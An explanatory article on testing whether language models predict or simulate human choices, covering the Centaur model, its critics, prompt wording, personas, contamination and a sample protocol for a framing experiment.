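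Shao and colleagues also counted how many predictions fell within 0.20 standard deviations of the human effect, allowing for statistical uncertainty. GPT-4 passed this test on 58 of the 156 comparisons. Predicting zero every time passed on 72, because many of the human effects were small, and those 72 included 42 of GPT-4's 58 passes. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 had learned something about the manipulations, since a model that ignored the manipulations would have passed fewer than two of those by chance.

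A newer model can miss an effect too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulated participants in two experiments where people learn how widely others share their concern about the climate. This changed real participants' beliefs about what others think and do by 0.351 standard deviations, compared with 0.065 for the simulated participants.

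## Does predicting human choices show human-like thinking?

A model could match people's average ratings, reproduce every effect and still arrive at its answers in a completely different way. Whether that matters depends on which of four achievements we credit it with. In the disease problem, these would be:

- **Showing the effect.** The model itself prefers the certain option when it reads about lives saved and the gamble when it reads about lives lost.
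- **Forecasting the effect.** The model reads a description of the experiment and predicts that most students will switch.
- **Imitating people.** The model answers so much like a student that a judge can't tell them apart, which is what a Turing test checks.
- **Using a similar process.** The model switches because it values outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed for people.

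None of these guarantees the others. A psychologist who knows the study can predict the switch without making it themselves, and a model that multiplies perfectly would have to add errors to its answers to pass as a person. GPT-4's success at ranking the effects in American survey experiments showed that it had some information about what influences people, but it didn't show that the same things influence GPT-4.

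### Centaur

The dispute over whether predicting human choices well is evidence of human-like thinking has centred on one model, Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*. They further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The researchers had rewritten each person's session as text. For a gambling task, for example, the text records which slot machine the person chose each time and how many points it gave. Centaur learned to predict only the parts of the text that record people's choices.

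Binz and colleagues scored the predictions by the probability p that Centaur gave to each choice a person actually made. Over T choices,

negative log-likelihood = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_T) / T

Lower scores are better. Assigning equal probability to two options scores ln 2, or 0.69. Centaur's average for new participants was 0.44, the same as if it had given every choice people made a probability of 0.64.

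To get that figure, the researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with Llama and with cognitive models psychologists had built for particular tasks, such as a formal version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory of gains and losses. Centaur predicted people's choices better than these specialised models in all but one experiment. Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on tasks that differed more and more from its training data.

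| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from Psych-101 | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the number of options varies by task. On the task with three options, the specialised model barely did better than random guessing, which scores ln 3, or 1.10, so beating it proves little. Centaur's advantage over Llama is more informative, since the two differ only in Centaur's extra training.

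That training also helped on Psych-201, a later and larger collection covering 208,021 people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur's predictions improved on tasks it had not been trained on, with an effect size of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). But instruction-tuned models, which are trained to act as assistants, predicted people's choices slightly worse than the same models had before tuning (an average effect size of 0.11), and so did reasoning models (0.14).

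Predicting new people in a familiar experiment is much easier than predicting people in a new one. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 models smaller than Centaur on Psych-101. With enough trainable parameters added, a model less than a hundredth of Centaur's size matched it on new participants. But on 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 did better than the best language model without this training.

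### Predicting one choice and playing a whole game

A prediction score can hide a failure, just as accuracy can. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses between two slot machines. For 50 rounds, machine 1 pays out 80% of the time and machine 2 pays out 20%. Then the odds swap without warning.

Suppose a person chooses machine 1 for 55 rounds and machine 2 for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, missing only the switch, which is what the experiment was designed to study. If the same model plays by itself, it will stay on one machine for all 100 rounds.

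When Centaur predicts a choice, it sees all of the person's earlier choices. Namazova and colleagues had it play by itself, adding its own choices to the prompt. After the swap, Centaur changed machines much less clearly than the simulated player they used for comparison, and in some runs it never changed. Llama predicted the simulated player's choices less accurately but behaved more like that player. Centaur also did badly on a test that was not in Psych-101, a card-sorting task in which people have to discover a hidden rule and notice when it changes. It made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the right one.

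Binz and colleagues had also run tests of this kind, with better results. In the two-step task, some of Centaur's runs looked like planning, some like habit and some like a mixture, as people's do. In the horizon task, another game with two slot machines, Centaur earned 54.12 points on average and people earned 52.78. Centaur also explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did.

Namazova and colleagues also used the horizon task, and concluded that Centaur failed it. People explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur didn't show this effect. The two findings are compatible if Centaur explores about the right amount on average but doesn't adjust to the number of rounds left, since an average can't reveal that failure.

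Whether Centaur could pass a Turing test would therefore depend on what the judge saw. A single choice would reveal almost nothing, but a judge who saw Centaur play 50 rounds on a machine that had mostly stopped paying would suspect it wasn't human.

### What happens when the instructions change?

People's choices follow patterns, such as repeating or alternating, so a model might predict them without using information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, raised this possibility after finding that Centaur kept much of its predictive success when the prompt contained little besides earlier choices.

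In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested the model on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. They removed the instructions, kept only the earlier choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.

| Prompt | Tasks on which Centaur beat the specialised model |
|---|---|
| Instructions removed | 4 of 4 |
| Instructions replaced by "always output J" | 4 of 4 |
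| Only earlier choices | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But it predicted people's choices significantly better with the original prompt than with any of the altered ones, so it was using some of the information Liu and Ding had removed.

Some press coverage of the study was inaccurate. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes the misleading instruction as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. The score measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, whether or not those choices were correct.

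The order to output J is also a weaker test than it seems, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do next. If the record shows someone ignoring the order for 30 rounds, a good model should predict that they will ignore it again. Removing the instructions has a similar weakness, because the remaining text can make the task obvious. In one of the four tasks, people decide whether to plant trees in two gardens, and the record still describes each tree and the points it earned or would have earned. The best evidence for a shortcut comes from the prompt with only earlier choices, where Centaur beat the specialised models on just two of the four tasks.

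Oh and Gobet removed information more systematically, using eight of their smaller models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

retention = (ln k − score with altered prompt) / (ln k − score with original prompt)

Here k is the number of options and the scores are negative log-likelihoods. If a model scores 0.50 on a two-option task with the instructions and 0.53 without them, its retention is (0.69 − 0.53) / (0.69 − 0.50), or about 0.84.

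The average was the same when they removed the instructions, so the instructions made little difference on average. When they also replaced what people saw and the results of their choices with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", retention fell to −0.12. With only the earlier choices and a list of the possible responses, it was −0.26. On average, patterns in people's choices alone were not enough, though Xie and Zhu's result held up on the two tasks of this kind that they had examined.

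Retention below zero means the models did worse than if they had given every option equal probability, so they must have made confident but wrong predictions. The unfamiliar wording may have made their predictions worse, in which case the drop exaggerates how much they depended on the missing information. Training a new model on the vague prompts would show how well a model can predict choices without that information.

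Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier rounds. This hardly changed the predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and the order carries no information, but it did change them in a task where each offer depends on the previous answer. The models were evidently using the structure of the tasks in these two cases. Both results come from smaller models, but they make it less likely that Centaur's success is mostly a trick.

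### Can a model without a theory explain anything?

Even if Centaur uses the right information, it may not use it as people do. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) compare such models to aeroplanes, which fly but don't explain how birds fly. Like Geirhos and colleagues, they argue that giving the same answers as people doesn't establish that a model reaches them by the same process. Centaur's training makes the problem worse because it rewards the model for matching people's choices, however it does so.

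Da Pelo and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on the two-step task. Five language models without Centaur's training, given information about how the task assigns rewards, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur had. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is rough. They estimated each model's probabilities by asking it the same question 150 times, whereas Centaur's score came directly from its token probabilities.

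Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur contains no theory. A theory of memory has to rule something out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. The method behind Centaur could fit data showing this pattern as easily as real data. If Centaur's predictions failed, nobody would know which idea about the mind to give up, because the fault could lie in the training data, the training method or any of 70 billion parameters.

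One of Binz and colleagues' tests seems to answer the first point. Centaur predicted people's behaviour in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, and people in the original study also found the artificial player harder to predict. So Centaur is better at predicting people than at predicting arbitrary behaviour. But the test doesn't address Orr and colleagues' objection, which is about what the same method could learn from other data.

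Brain scans provide another possible link to human thinking. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted the brain activity of 94 people playing the two-step task better than Llama's did. But a brain and a model responding to the same game both carry information about it, so activity in one can predict activity in the other even if they process that information differently.

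### Using Centaur to find a theory

Binz and colleagues' best answer to the charge that Centaur explains nothing is that it can help researchers find an explanation. They demonstrated this with a study in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, approved of each.

The researchers first asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formal rule and scored it with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises both poor predictions and extra parameters, so lower is better. The rule beat the three strategies considered in the original study, but it scored 181.7 to Centaur's 72.5, so it had clearly missed something predictable about the choices.

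To find it, they looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert preferred it. For example, experts who are right 90% and 60% of the time might approve product A, while experts who are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time approve product B. The rule predicts B, but some people choose A.

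The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the number of approvals and the reliability of the experts. The new model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and anyone can read its proposed explanation of how people choose. Because the researchers built it after looking at the choices it had to explain, data from new participants would be a stronger test.

*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) automated the procedure by having a reasoning model revise the theory wherever Centaur exposed a gap. This again produced a readable model that predicted choices about as well as the noise in the data allowed, though the task was again a choice between options with several attributes.

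Oh and Gobet recommend this use for their own models. They regard the models as estimates of how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and therefore how much a theory still has to explain, rather than as theories of the mind. This position is reasonable even if Centaur doesn't think like a person, but it does require Centaur's predictions to be good, so this use is safest for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

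### Tests that could separate two processes

When two processes give the same answers in ordinary conditions, more data from those conditions won't distinguish them. In most photographs, an elephant's shape and skin texture appear together. A classifier that relies on texture will give the same label as a person who relies on shape, and a benchmark of a million such photographs would only make the two look more alike. Geirhos and colleagues told them apart by using pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

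Memory offers a similar test for Centaur. People can usually repeat about seven digits. In *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news article for *Science*, O'Grady (2025) reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues got Centaur to recall up to 256. Centaur and a person might have scored the same on short lists, but the longer lists showed that Centaur doesn't share the human limit, probably because the whole list stays in its prompt. Bowers and colleagues also got Centaur to give a reaction time of 1 millisecond, which no person could achieve.

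Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that Centaur never faced severe tests of this kind, and that even passing them would not amount to an explanation. The digit results don't show that Centaur is wrong about everything else. A model could have an unlimited memory and still weigh gains and losses as people do, so each proposed similarity needs its own test.

Da Pelo and colleagues note that people plan less in the two-step task when their working memory is overloaded. To test whether Centaur does the same, a researcher could give it the task with and without a list of digits to remember. If the list made no difference to its planning, that would be good evidence that Centaur plans differently from people. If its planning declined, that would be weaker evidence of a similar process, because a model trained on people's choices could have learned to copy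 the decline without having the memory limit that causes it.

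## What can go wrong when a human experiment is given to a model?

Psychologists designed most classic experiments for people who have never heard of the experiment, understand the instructions, and stay the same person whichever condition they are in. All three assumptions may be false for a language model, so copying the questions into a prompt can produce a different experiment from the one people took part in.

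### Models that know the experiment

In Solomon Asch's experiment on conformity, a participant says which of three lines is as long as a reference line. Several people working for the experimenter answer first, and all give the same wrong answer. Participants then give that answer too about a third of the time. A language model that does the same might be yielding to the majority. But its training data may contain descriptions of the experiment, a problem known as contamination, and the model might be reproducing the famous result.

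Joy Bose tried to separate these explanations in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, which covers seven classic experiments and 41,904 trials. In the named condition, the prompt identified the experiment. In the blind condition, it presented the same task as routine. Bose ran both conditions with the textbook materials and with invented ones that had the same structure, such as strings of symbols instead of lines. Five of the seven experiments gave usable results, and the table shows four of them for one model, gpt-oss-120b.

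| | People | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity (wrong answers copied) | 37% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
| Framing (shift between wordings) | 50 points | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 |
| Anchoring index | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost (extra decisions to continue) | 35 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. When the model went along with the group, it first stated the correct answer, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. Two Llama models ignored the majority even when the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt also described Llama 3.3 70B as warm and cooperative, that model conformed on 46% of trials with lines but only 4% with strings of symbols, which suggests that it was recalling the original experiment.

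The framing effect was larger with the invented scenario, so gpt-oss-120b wasn't just repeating the textbook figures. It may still have been reproducing the effect that a framing experiment is supposed to show, or treating the name as an instruction. A researcher could test this by giving the conformity task the wrong name and seeing which effect appears, but Bose hasn't yet done so.

The model's anchoring depended on whether it could already answer the question. An anchoring index of 0 means that the irrelevant number had no influence on the answer, and 1 means that the model more or less repeated the number. The model ignored the number when it could already answer, and repeated it when the question was about an invented commodity. There it had no other information, so using the number was arguably sensible. People usually know a little about the quantity, and their index falls in between.

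The sunk-cost effect never appeared, whatever the label, materials or persona. However, the scenarios stated outright that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, and the human figure comes from other studies. People given the same strong hint might also have made fewer mistakes.

In the fifth experiment, participants divide points between their own group and another, with both groups practically meaningless. The model often refused. When the prompt used the textbook groups and named the experiment, the model refused 24% of the time without a persona but only about 2% with one, whether agreeable or disagreeable. Naming the experiment raised refusals from 14% to 24% for the textbook groups but lowered them from 19% to 10% for groups formed by a coin flip.

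Refusals can create or hide an effect if they are more common in one condition than another. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs in each of two conditions would favour their own group. If 24 runs refuse in one condition, and all of them would have shown favouritism, only 26 of the remaining 76 (34%) will show it. The conditions will seem to differ although the underlying tendency is the same. Bose almost missed the refusals because the software at first recorded them as unreadable answers. It searched for straight apostrophes, but the model had used curly ones.

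Bose ran four of these five experiments on only one model, with one scenario for each kind of framing material. The results show that naming an experiment can produce an effect, but not how often it does.

Writing new materials can help, but they need controls too. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023) gives the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small", "it" refers to the suitcase; with "large" instead of "small", "it" refers to the trophy. By 2020, language models were more than 90% accurate. Researchers then removed the first half of each sentence, leaving fragments such as "because it's too large". Nobody could work out the referent from these fragments, yet models still chose the correct one more often than chance, so word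 associations must have helped them.

### Tasks that are harder for one side

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular test. Babies of six to nine months, for example, look at an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to people and machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020).

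In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) looked for the same problem in AI models. A task demand is a requirement unrelated to the ability the researcher wants to measure. Using larger numbers is a fair way to make an arithmetic test harder, but putting the sum into a story adds a task demand because the solver must also read well.

Hu and Frank gave 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters two versions of four tasks, one less demanding than the other. In the less demanding version of the analogies and trick problems, the models chose between given answers instead of writing their own. In the less demanding version of the grammar and word prediction tasks, the researchers read the answer from the model's token probabilities instead of asking it a question. The models generally did better on the less demanding version, and the gap tended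 to be larger in smaller models. This relationship between model size and the gap was statistically significant for every task except the trick problems.

Guessing may explain part of the gap for analogies, because a model that guesses will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will rarely write the right answer itself. Guessing can't explain the result for grammar, where it gives 50% in both versions, although that result was only just significant (p = 0.046).

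None of these models had been instruction-tuned, and current models handle direct questions much better. But other task demands still affect performance. OpenAI's o3, for example, solved far fewer ConceptARC puzzles when they were presented as pictures than as text.

Giving people and models unequal help can also distort a comparison. In 2022, Andrew Lampinen re-examined a study that compared people and language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received neither. With a short prompt containing examples, large models did better than the people had. Ivanova recommends giving people and models the same instructions and practice by default, and explaining any exceptions.

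### Wording, order and temperature

A researcher can put the same question to a model in many ways. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common ways to describe a simulated person, including "You are", "Think of" and a name such as Ms. Garcia. With these nine descriptions, five models, three temperatures and two orders for the answer options, a researcher could run 270 versions of one experiment. If there were no effect, about 13 or 14 versions would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Cummins (2025) warns in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* that such choices could produce another unreliable literature, as they have in research on people.

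Bose describes a 2026 study by Pagliaro that measured how much wording matters across eleven biases and eight models. For most of the biases, differences between versions of the prompt caused more uncertainty than random variation between runs. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) also found that results varied strongly with the wording and order of the prompt.

Option order matters because many models favour a particular position. The models in *CogBias*, for example, favoured the first option. If the certain option in the disease problem always came first, a model with that bias would look cautious under both wordings, leaving little room for a framing effect. To deal with this, Hu and Frank asked each of their grammar questions in both orders and averaged the results.

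Temperature can change the size of an effect even when nothing else changes. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers. At a temperature of 1, it picks the certain option with a probability of 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under the other, an effect of 10 points. In a second example the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.60. The formula for temperature gives these effects:

| Temperature | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.90 and 0.60 |
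|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 30 points |
| 0.25 | 38 points | 16 points |
| 0 | 100 points | 0 points |

At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the more probable answer. This turns a slight preference into a complete reversal in the first example and hides a real effect in the second. Some researchers choose 0 to make their results repeatable, as Hoq and Weninger did in their headline experiment. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) argues that this treats variation in answers, a normal feature of language models, as a flaw. People's answers vary too, and psychologists deal with that by collecting many of them.

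### A thousand runs are not a thousand people

With 10,000 runs per condition, a difference between 50% and 52% is statistically significant. The researcher can be fairly sure that this model responds differently to these two prompts. But the runs, however many there are, contain no information about what would happen with another wording, another scenario or another model.

The effective number of independent answers in n runs is

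n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. If ρ is 0, every run counts in full, and if it is 1, they all count as one. In one of Jhang's tests of Google's Gemma 4 26B, ρ was 0.87, so two runs were worth 1.07 independent answers. At that correlation, a thousand runs would be worth only 1.15.

One of the two experiments that Bose had to exclude tested false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's preferences. It failed because the "others" were repeated runs of the same model, which agreed far more than people would. The model's modest estimates therefore came out 4 to 19 points too low, the reverse of the human error. Comparing the estimates with real people's preferences would solve the problem.

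The general remedy is to vary whatever the conclusion is supposed to cover. The University of Marburg's *Neue Publikation zur Evaluierung von Large Language Models* (2026) describes a workflow that separates variation between test items, variation due to models and prompts, and variation between repeated runs. A pilot study can then show where more data would help. Before its main experiment, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) repeatedly drew smaller samples from earlier data, with 5 to 60 simulated participants or 10 to 80 rating trials each, to check how precise its estimates would be.

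### Personas that change more than one thing

Random assignment balances people's incomes, habits and health across conditions. But a prompt gives only some of a simulated participant's characteristics, and the model fills in the rest. If the stated age changes from 30 to 70, the model may also assume a different income or worse health, and any of these changes could affect the answer.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, used prices to measure confounding, which here means that changing the price also changed what the model assumed about other things. They described 40 supermarket products to GPT-4o-mini at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price, and asked it to fill in missing details. At higher prices, the model assumed that the customer had paid more last time, that a rival product cost more, and that the product would keep for longer.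 These guesses are reasonable for a real shop, but they spoil an experiment on price, because $8 seems less expensive if the rival product also costs $8.

When Gui and Toubia asked roughly 1,000 Americans whether they would buy certain products, fewer said yes as the price rose. Customers simulated by an AI model at first became more willing to buy as the price rose, then less willing.

Adding the missing details to the prompt helps only up to a point. When the prompt fixed the price of a rival cola at $8.26, simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola at or below that price and never above it. Real shoppers don't pay such close attention to one rival's price. In another test, the average error in predicted purchase probabilities was 0.225 when the prompt gave 14 demographic details. It fell to 0.097 when the researchers added a score for how freely the person spends money, then rose to 0.203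 as they added ten more traits.

Gui and Toubia had more success when they told the model that the price was drawn at random from a given range. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's error from 0.532 to 0.397 and helped every model they tested. But they also told the model to be an expert in predicting customer behaviour, whereas in the old prompt they had told it to be a customer, so either change could explain the improvement. With the new prompt, the model forecasts how people behave, which suits market research better than a study of the model's own biases.

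A model can also change the person it is simulating in response to what happens during the experiment. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two AI health coaches. If the coach is technical, the model may start playing a serious athlete. If the coach speaks in general terms, it may play someone less active. If the second man is more satisfied, it may be only because he is easier to please.

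Lin and colleagues suggest asking the simulated participant about something the manipulation can't have changed, such as race. If the answers differ between conditions, the model is no longer simulating the same people. Adding details to the persona can reduce the difference, mainly when those details are relevant to both the manipulation and the outcome.

Even explicit instructions may not hold a trait constant. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed a persona's attitude to risk and found that models also changed their choice between an orange and a grey phone case. Stating a definite colour preference nearly eliminated this effect, but stating that the person had no preference did not. An irrelevant choice still shifted by more than 15 percentage points in 38 to 76% of scenarios, depending on the model. In simulated investment decisions,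 adding meaningless colour labels to the brochures changed the estimated effect of risk preference by 25.5 points.

A persona can also determine the model's response regardless of the manipulation. In Bose's other excluded experiment, a stranger sometimes did the participant a favour before asking for a costly one in return. Agreeable personas always said yes and disagreeable ones almost never did, so the favour could make no difference. Also running the experiment without a persona would reveal this. More elaborate simulations aren't a reliable solution, since *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) cites a study by Li and Ji of eleven interventions and 59,508 people in which more realistic prompts did not reliably give more accurate effects.

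### Human data with problems of their own

A model may seem to differ from people because the human result is wrong. If a model showed no preference for the helpful triangle in the puppet show, it would differ from the infants tested in 2007 but match those in the 2024 replication across 37 laboratories. HumanStudy-Bench reduces this risk by using only findings that later research supported. But even a reliable finding may not apply once a researcher rewords the task for a model, so Ivanova recommends testing people on the same items, with the same wording, as the model.

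A study's participants may also be a narrow group. Tversky and Kahneman's participants in the disease problem were students at two North American universities. Psychologists call such samples WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Ivanova points out that WEIRD people also wrote a disproportionate share of models' training text. A model may therefore match a study's participants partly because its training text over-represents the same population, and it may match people elsewhere much less well. Gui and Toubia paid extra for a sample representative of the US population, which is better than using students but still covers only one country.

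Participants recruited online may ask a chatbot for the answers. Suppose people would give an average rating of 60 and a chatbot would give 80. If a fifth of the participants copied the chatbot, the recorded human average would be 64, and a model that also gives 80 would look more human-like than it is. Attention checks help little, since a chatbot can pass them. Data from before chatbots became common don't have this problem, but they are more likely to be in a model's training data. Testing new participants in a supervised room avoids both problems but costs more.

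### A protocol for one experiment

Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, discuss how to design tasks that account for randomness, prompt variation and contamination, and how to interpret the results. Ivanova's 14 recommendations address many of the same issues. The protocol below uses this kind of advice to test whether describing a choice in terms of losses instead of gains changes a model's preference, as it does in people. The scenarios and numbers are invented.

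1. List the rival explanations first. A model might shift because the description influences its choices or because it remembers the disease problem. A shift on the original problem is about equally likely under both explanations, so it can't distinguish between them.

2. Write 40 new scenarios with different content and numbers. In one, a frost threatens 900 trees. The certain option saves 300 of them in the gain version and lets 600 die in the loss version. Keep the original disease problem as a separate test of contamination.

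3. Check that the model understands the task. In a separate conversation, ask how many trees survive under each option. Add a few scenarios in which one option is clearly better, to make sure that the model is using the numbers.

4. Give people and the model the same text. Each person answers one version of one scenario, just as the model starts a new conversation for each question. With 30 people per version, this takes 2,400 people.

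5. Use four wordings of the instructions and both option orders, with ten runs of each combination. This gives 6,400 answers per model. Leave out personas and the name of the experiment, and keep the temperature at its default. Include models with downloadable weights, because a company can change or withdraw a closed model.

6. Before collecting the data, decide how to score answers and which comparison is the main one. Record refusals as a separate outcome and report them for each condition.

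7. Calculate the effect separately for each scenario, then average the 40 effects. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 20 points across scenarios, the standard error of the average is at most about 3.4 points. Ten times as many runs would lower it only to 3.2, while twice as many scenarios would lower it to 2.4.

8. Publish every prompt and answer, with the model versions and dates. Report the results for each wording and option order as well as the average.

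If the shift appears only in the original disease problem, the model is probably recalling a famous result. If it appears across the new scenarios, wordings and orders, the description influences the model's choices, and researchers can use the human data to check whether the effect is as strong as in people. Testing whether the model values outcomes relative to a reference point, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed for people, would take another experiment, such as one that changes the reference point but keeps the words "saved" and "die".

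## When should a model be judged by correct answers, and when by likeness to people?

The right test depends on what the evaluator needs to know. If the question is whether a model writes working code, a program can run the code and check the result, so no human participants are needed. Testing whether a model responds to framing as people do requires human data, and the protocol for one framing experiment calls for 2,400 people.

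| What the model is for | What the evaluator needs to know | Should the model make human errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs, code, protein structures | Is the answer correct? | No |
| Simulating participants | Do the answers vary and shift as people's do? | Yes |
| Tutoring, advising, negotiating | Can the model tell where people will go wrong? | No, but it should predict them |

### Tasks with a correct answer

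Ying and colleagues want evaluators to compare models with people on many tasks, but not on proofs, code or protein structures, where they warn that copying human errors could be counterproductive. Similarly, a model that does accounts should not make the mistake people usually make in the potato and camera problem.

Because benchmarks take few resources to run, a developer can also repeat one after every change to a model to see whether something has broken. Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, criticise large benchmarks on several grounds but call the standardisation they have brought an undeniable benefit. Unlike the answer to a sum, the human data needed for comparisons with people vary with who takes part.

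An answer key also shows which changes are improvements. A model that becomes more accurate on a mathematics test has improved. If an irrelevant number influences a model's estimates more than before, the model is a worse adviser but perhaps a better simulation of a human participant.

### Standing in for people

For a simulated participant, being too rational is an error. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* includes an experiment in which people repeatedly forecast the next value in a series. The size of their reaction to each new value is α in

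new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest value − old forecast)

The best α is 0 in a stable series, where the ups and downs are only noise, and 0.94 in an unstable one, where most changes last. If the old forecast was 100 and the latest value is 120, the best new forecast is 100 in the stable series and about 119 in the unstable one. People react too much to the stable series and too little to the unstable one. The models did the same, to varying degrees, but across the experiments with a single decision-maker, their decisions were on average closer to the best ones than people's were. Scoring the models against an answer key would count this in their favour, but it would mislead a company that wants to know how badly its own planners will forecast.

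### Predicting mistakes without making them

A tutor should know that the camera costs 20 cents and that many pupils will say 40. A model's accuracy on the problem shows only whether it knows the correct answer.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested how well models predict people's choices, using 9,831 choices between gambles. Suppose the options are $5 for certain and an even chance of $12 or nothing. The gamble pays $6 on average, so it has the higher expected value, but a cautious person may still take the $5. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before predicting a participant's choices, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule "take the higher expected value". People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions.

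Part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 comes from the format. The rule and GPT-4o each picked one option per problem, while the human data are the shares of people who chose each option, which can't perfectly match an all-or-nothing rule. But when the models predicted those shares instead, their predictions followed expected value almost as closely. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

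People make a similar mistake about one another. In a second task, people and models saw which set of objects someone had chosen and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's, and both were consistent with assuming that others choose rationally. A human judge may therefore find a model's wrong predictions about people convincing.

Those models date from 2024, but later studies have found similar problems. In the beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all players reasoned perfectly and expected the same of each other, they would all choose 0. But if real players average 36, the winning number is 24, and a model that picks 5 loses. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, models including ChatGPT and Claude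 often lost by picking too low, whether their opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked over 20 models how hard exam questions would be for students. Although the models saw the correct answers, their estimates had an average rank correlation of just 0.28 with the difficulty measured on real students. The correlation was 0.41 for school mathematics and 0.13 for the US medical licensing exam. More capable models were not reliably better. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The advanced models tended to overestimate students' ability. Averaging estimates made from several points of view, such as a weak student's and a strong student's, raised the overall correlation to 0.35 and GPT-5's to 0.47.

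Pilli and Nallur (2026) got more encouraging results in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*. A chatbot gave 1,648 people decision problems designed to produce a framing effect or a status quo bias, which is a preference for the existing option. Some people first had an easy chat about their taste in music. Others had to keep track of four artists, each described by comparison with the others, and this extra mental effort made some of the biases stronger. Models then predicted each person's choice from the conversation and demographic facts. Accuracy was mixed, but the predictions reproduced both the biases and their increase under mental effort. The GPT-4 family again did better than GPT-5.

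Pilli and Nallur checked the biases separately because a model that always predicts the most common choice can be quite accurate without matching how people's choices are distributed.

Tests like these can still be benchmarks, with an answer key that records what people did instead of what they should have done. Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, may predict people better, but a developer can't infer this from their maths scores.

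### Moral judgments

Nobody can build a checker for whether an act is permissible. Ying and colleagues argue that scoring such judgments against a single label is fundamentally misguided, and that evaluators need to compare a model's answers with the full distribution of human answers.

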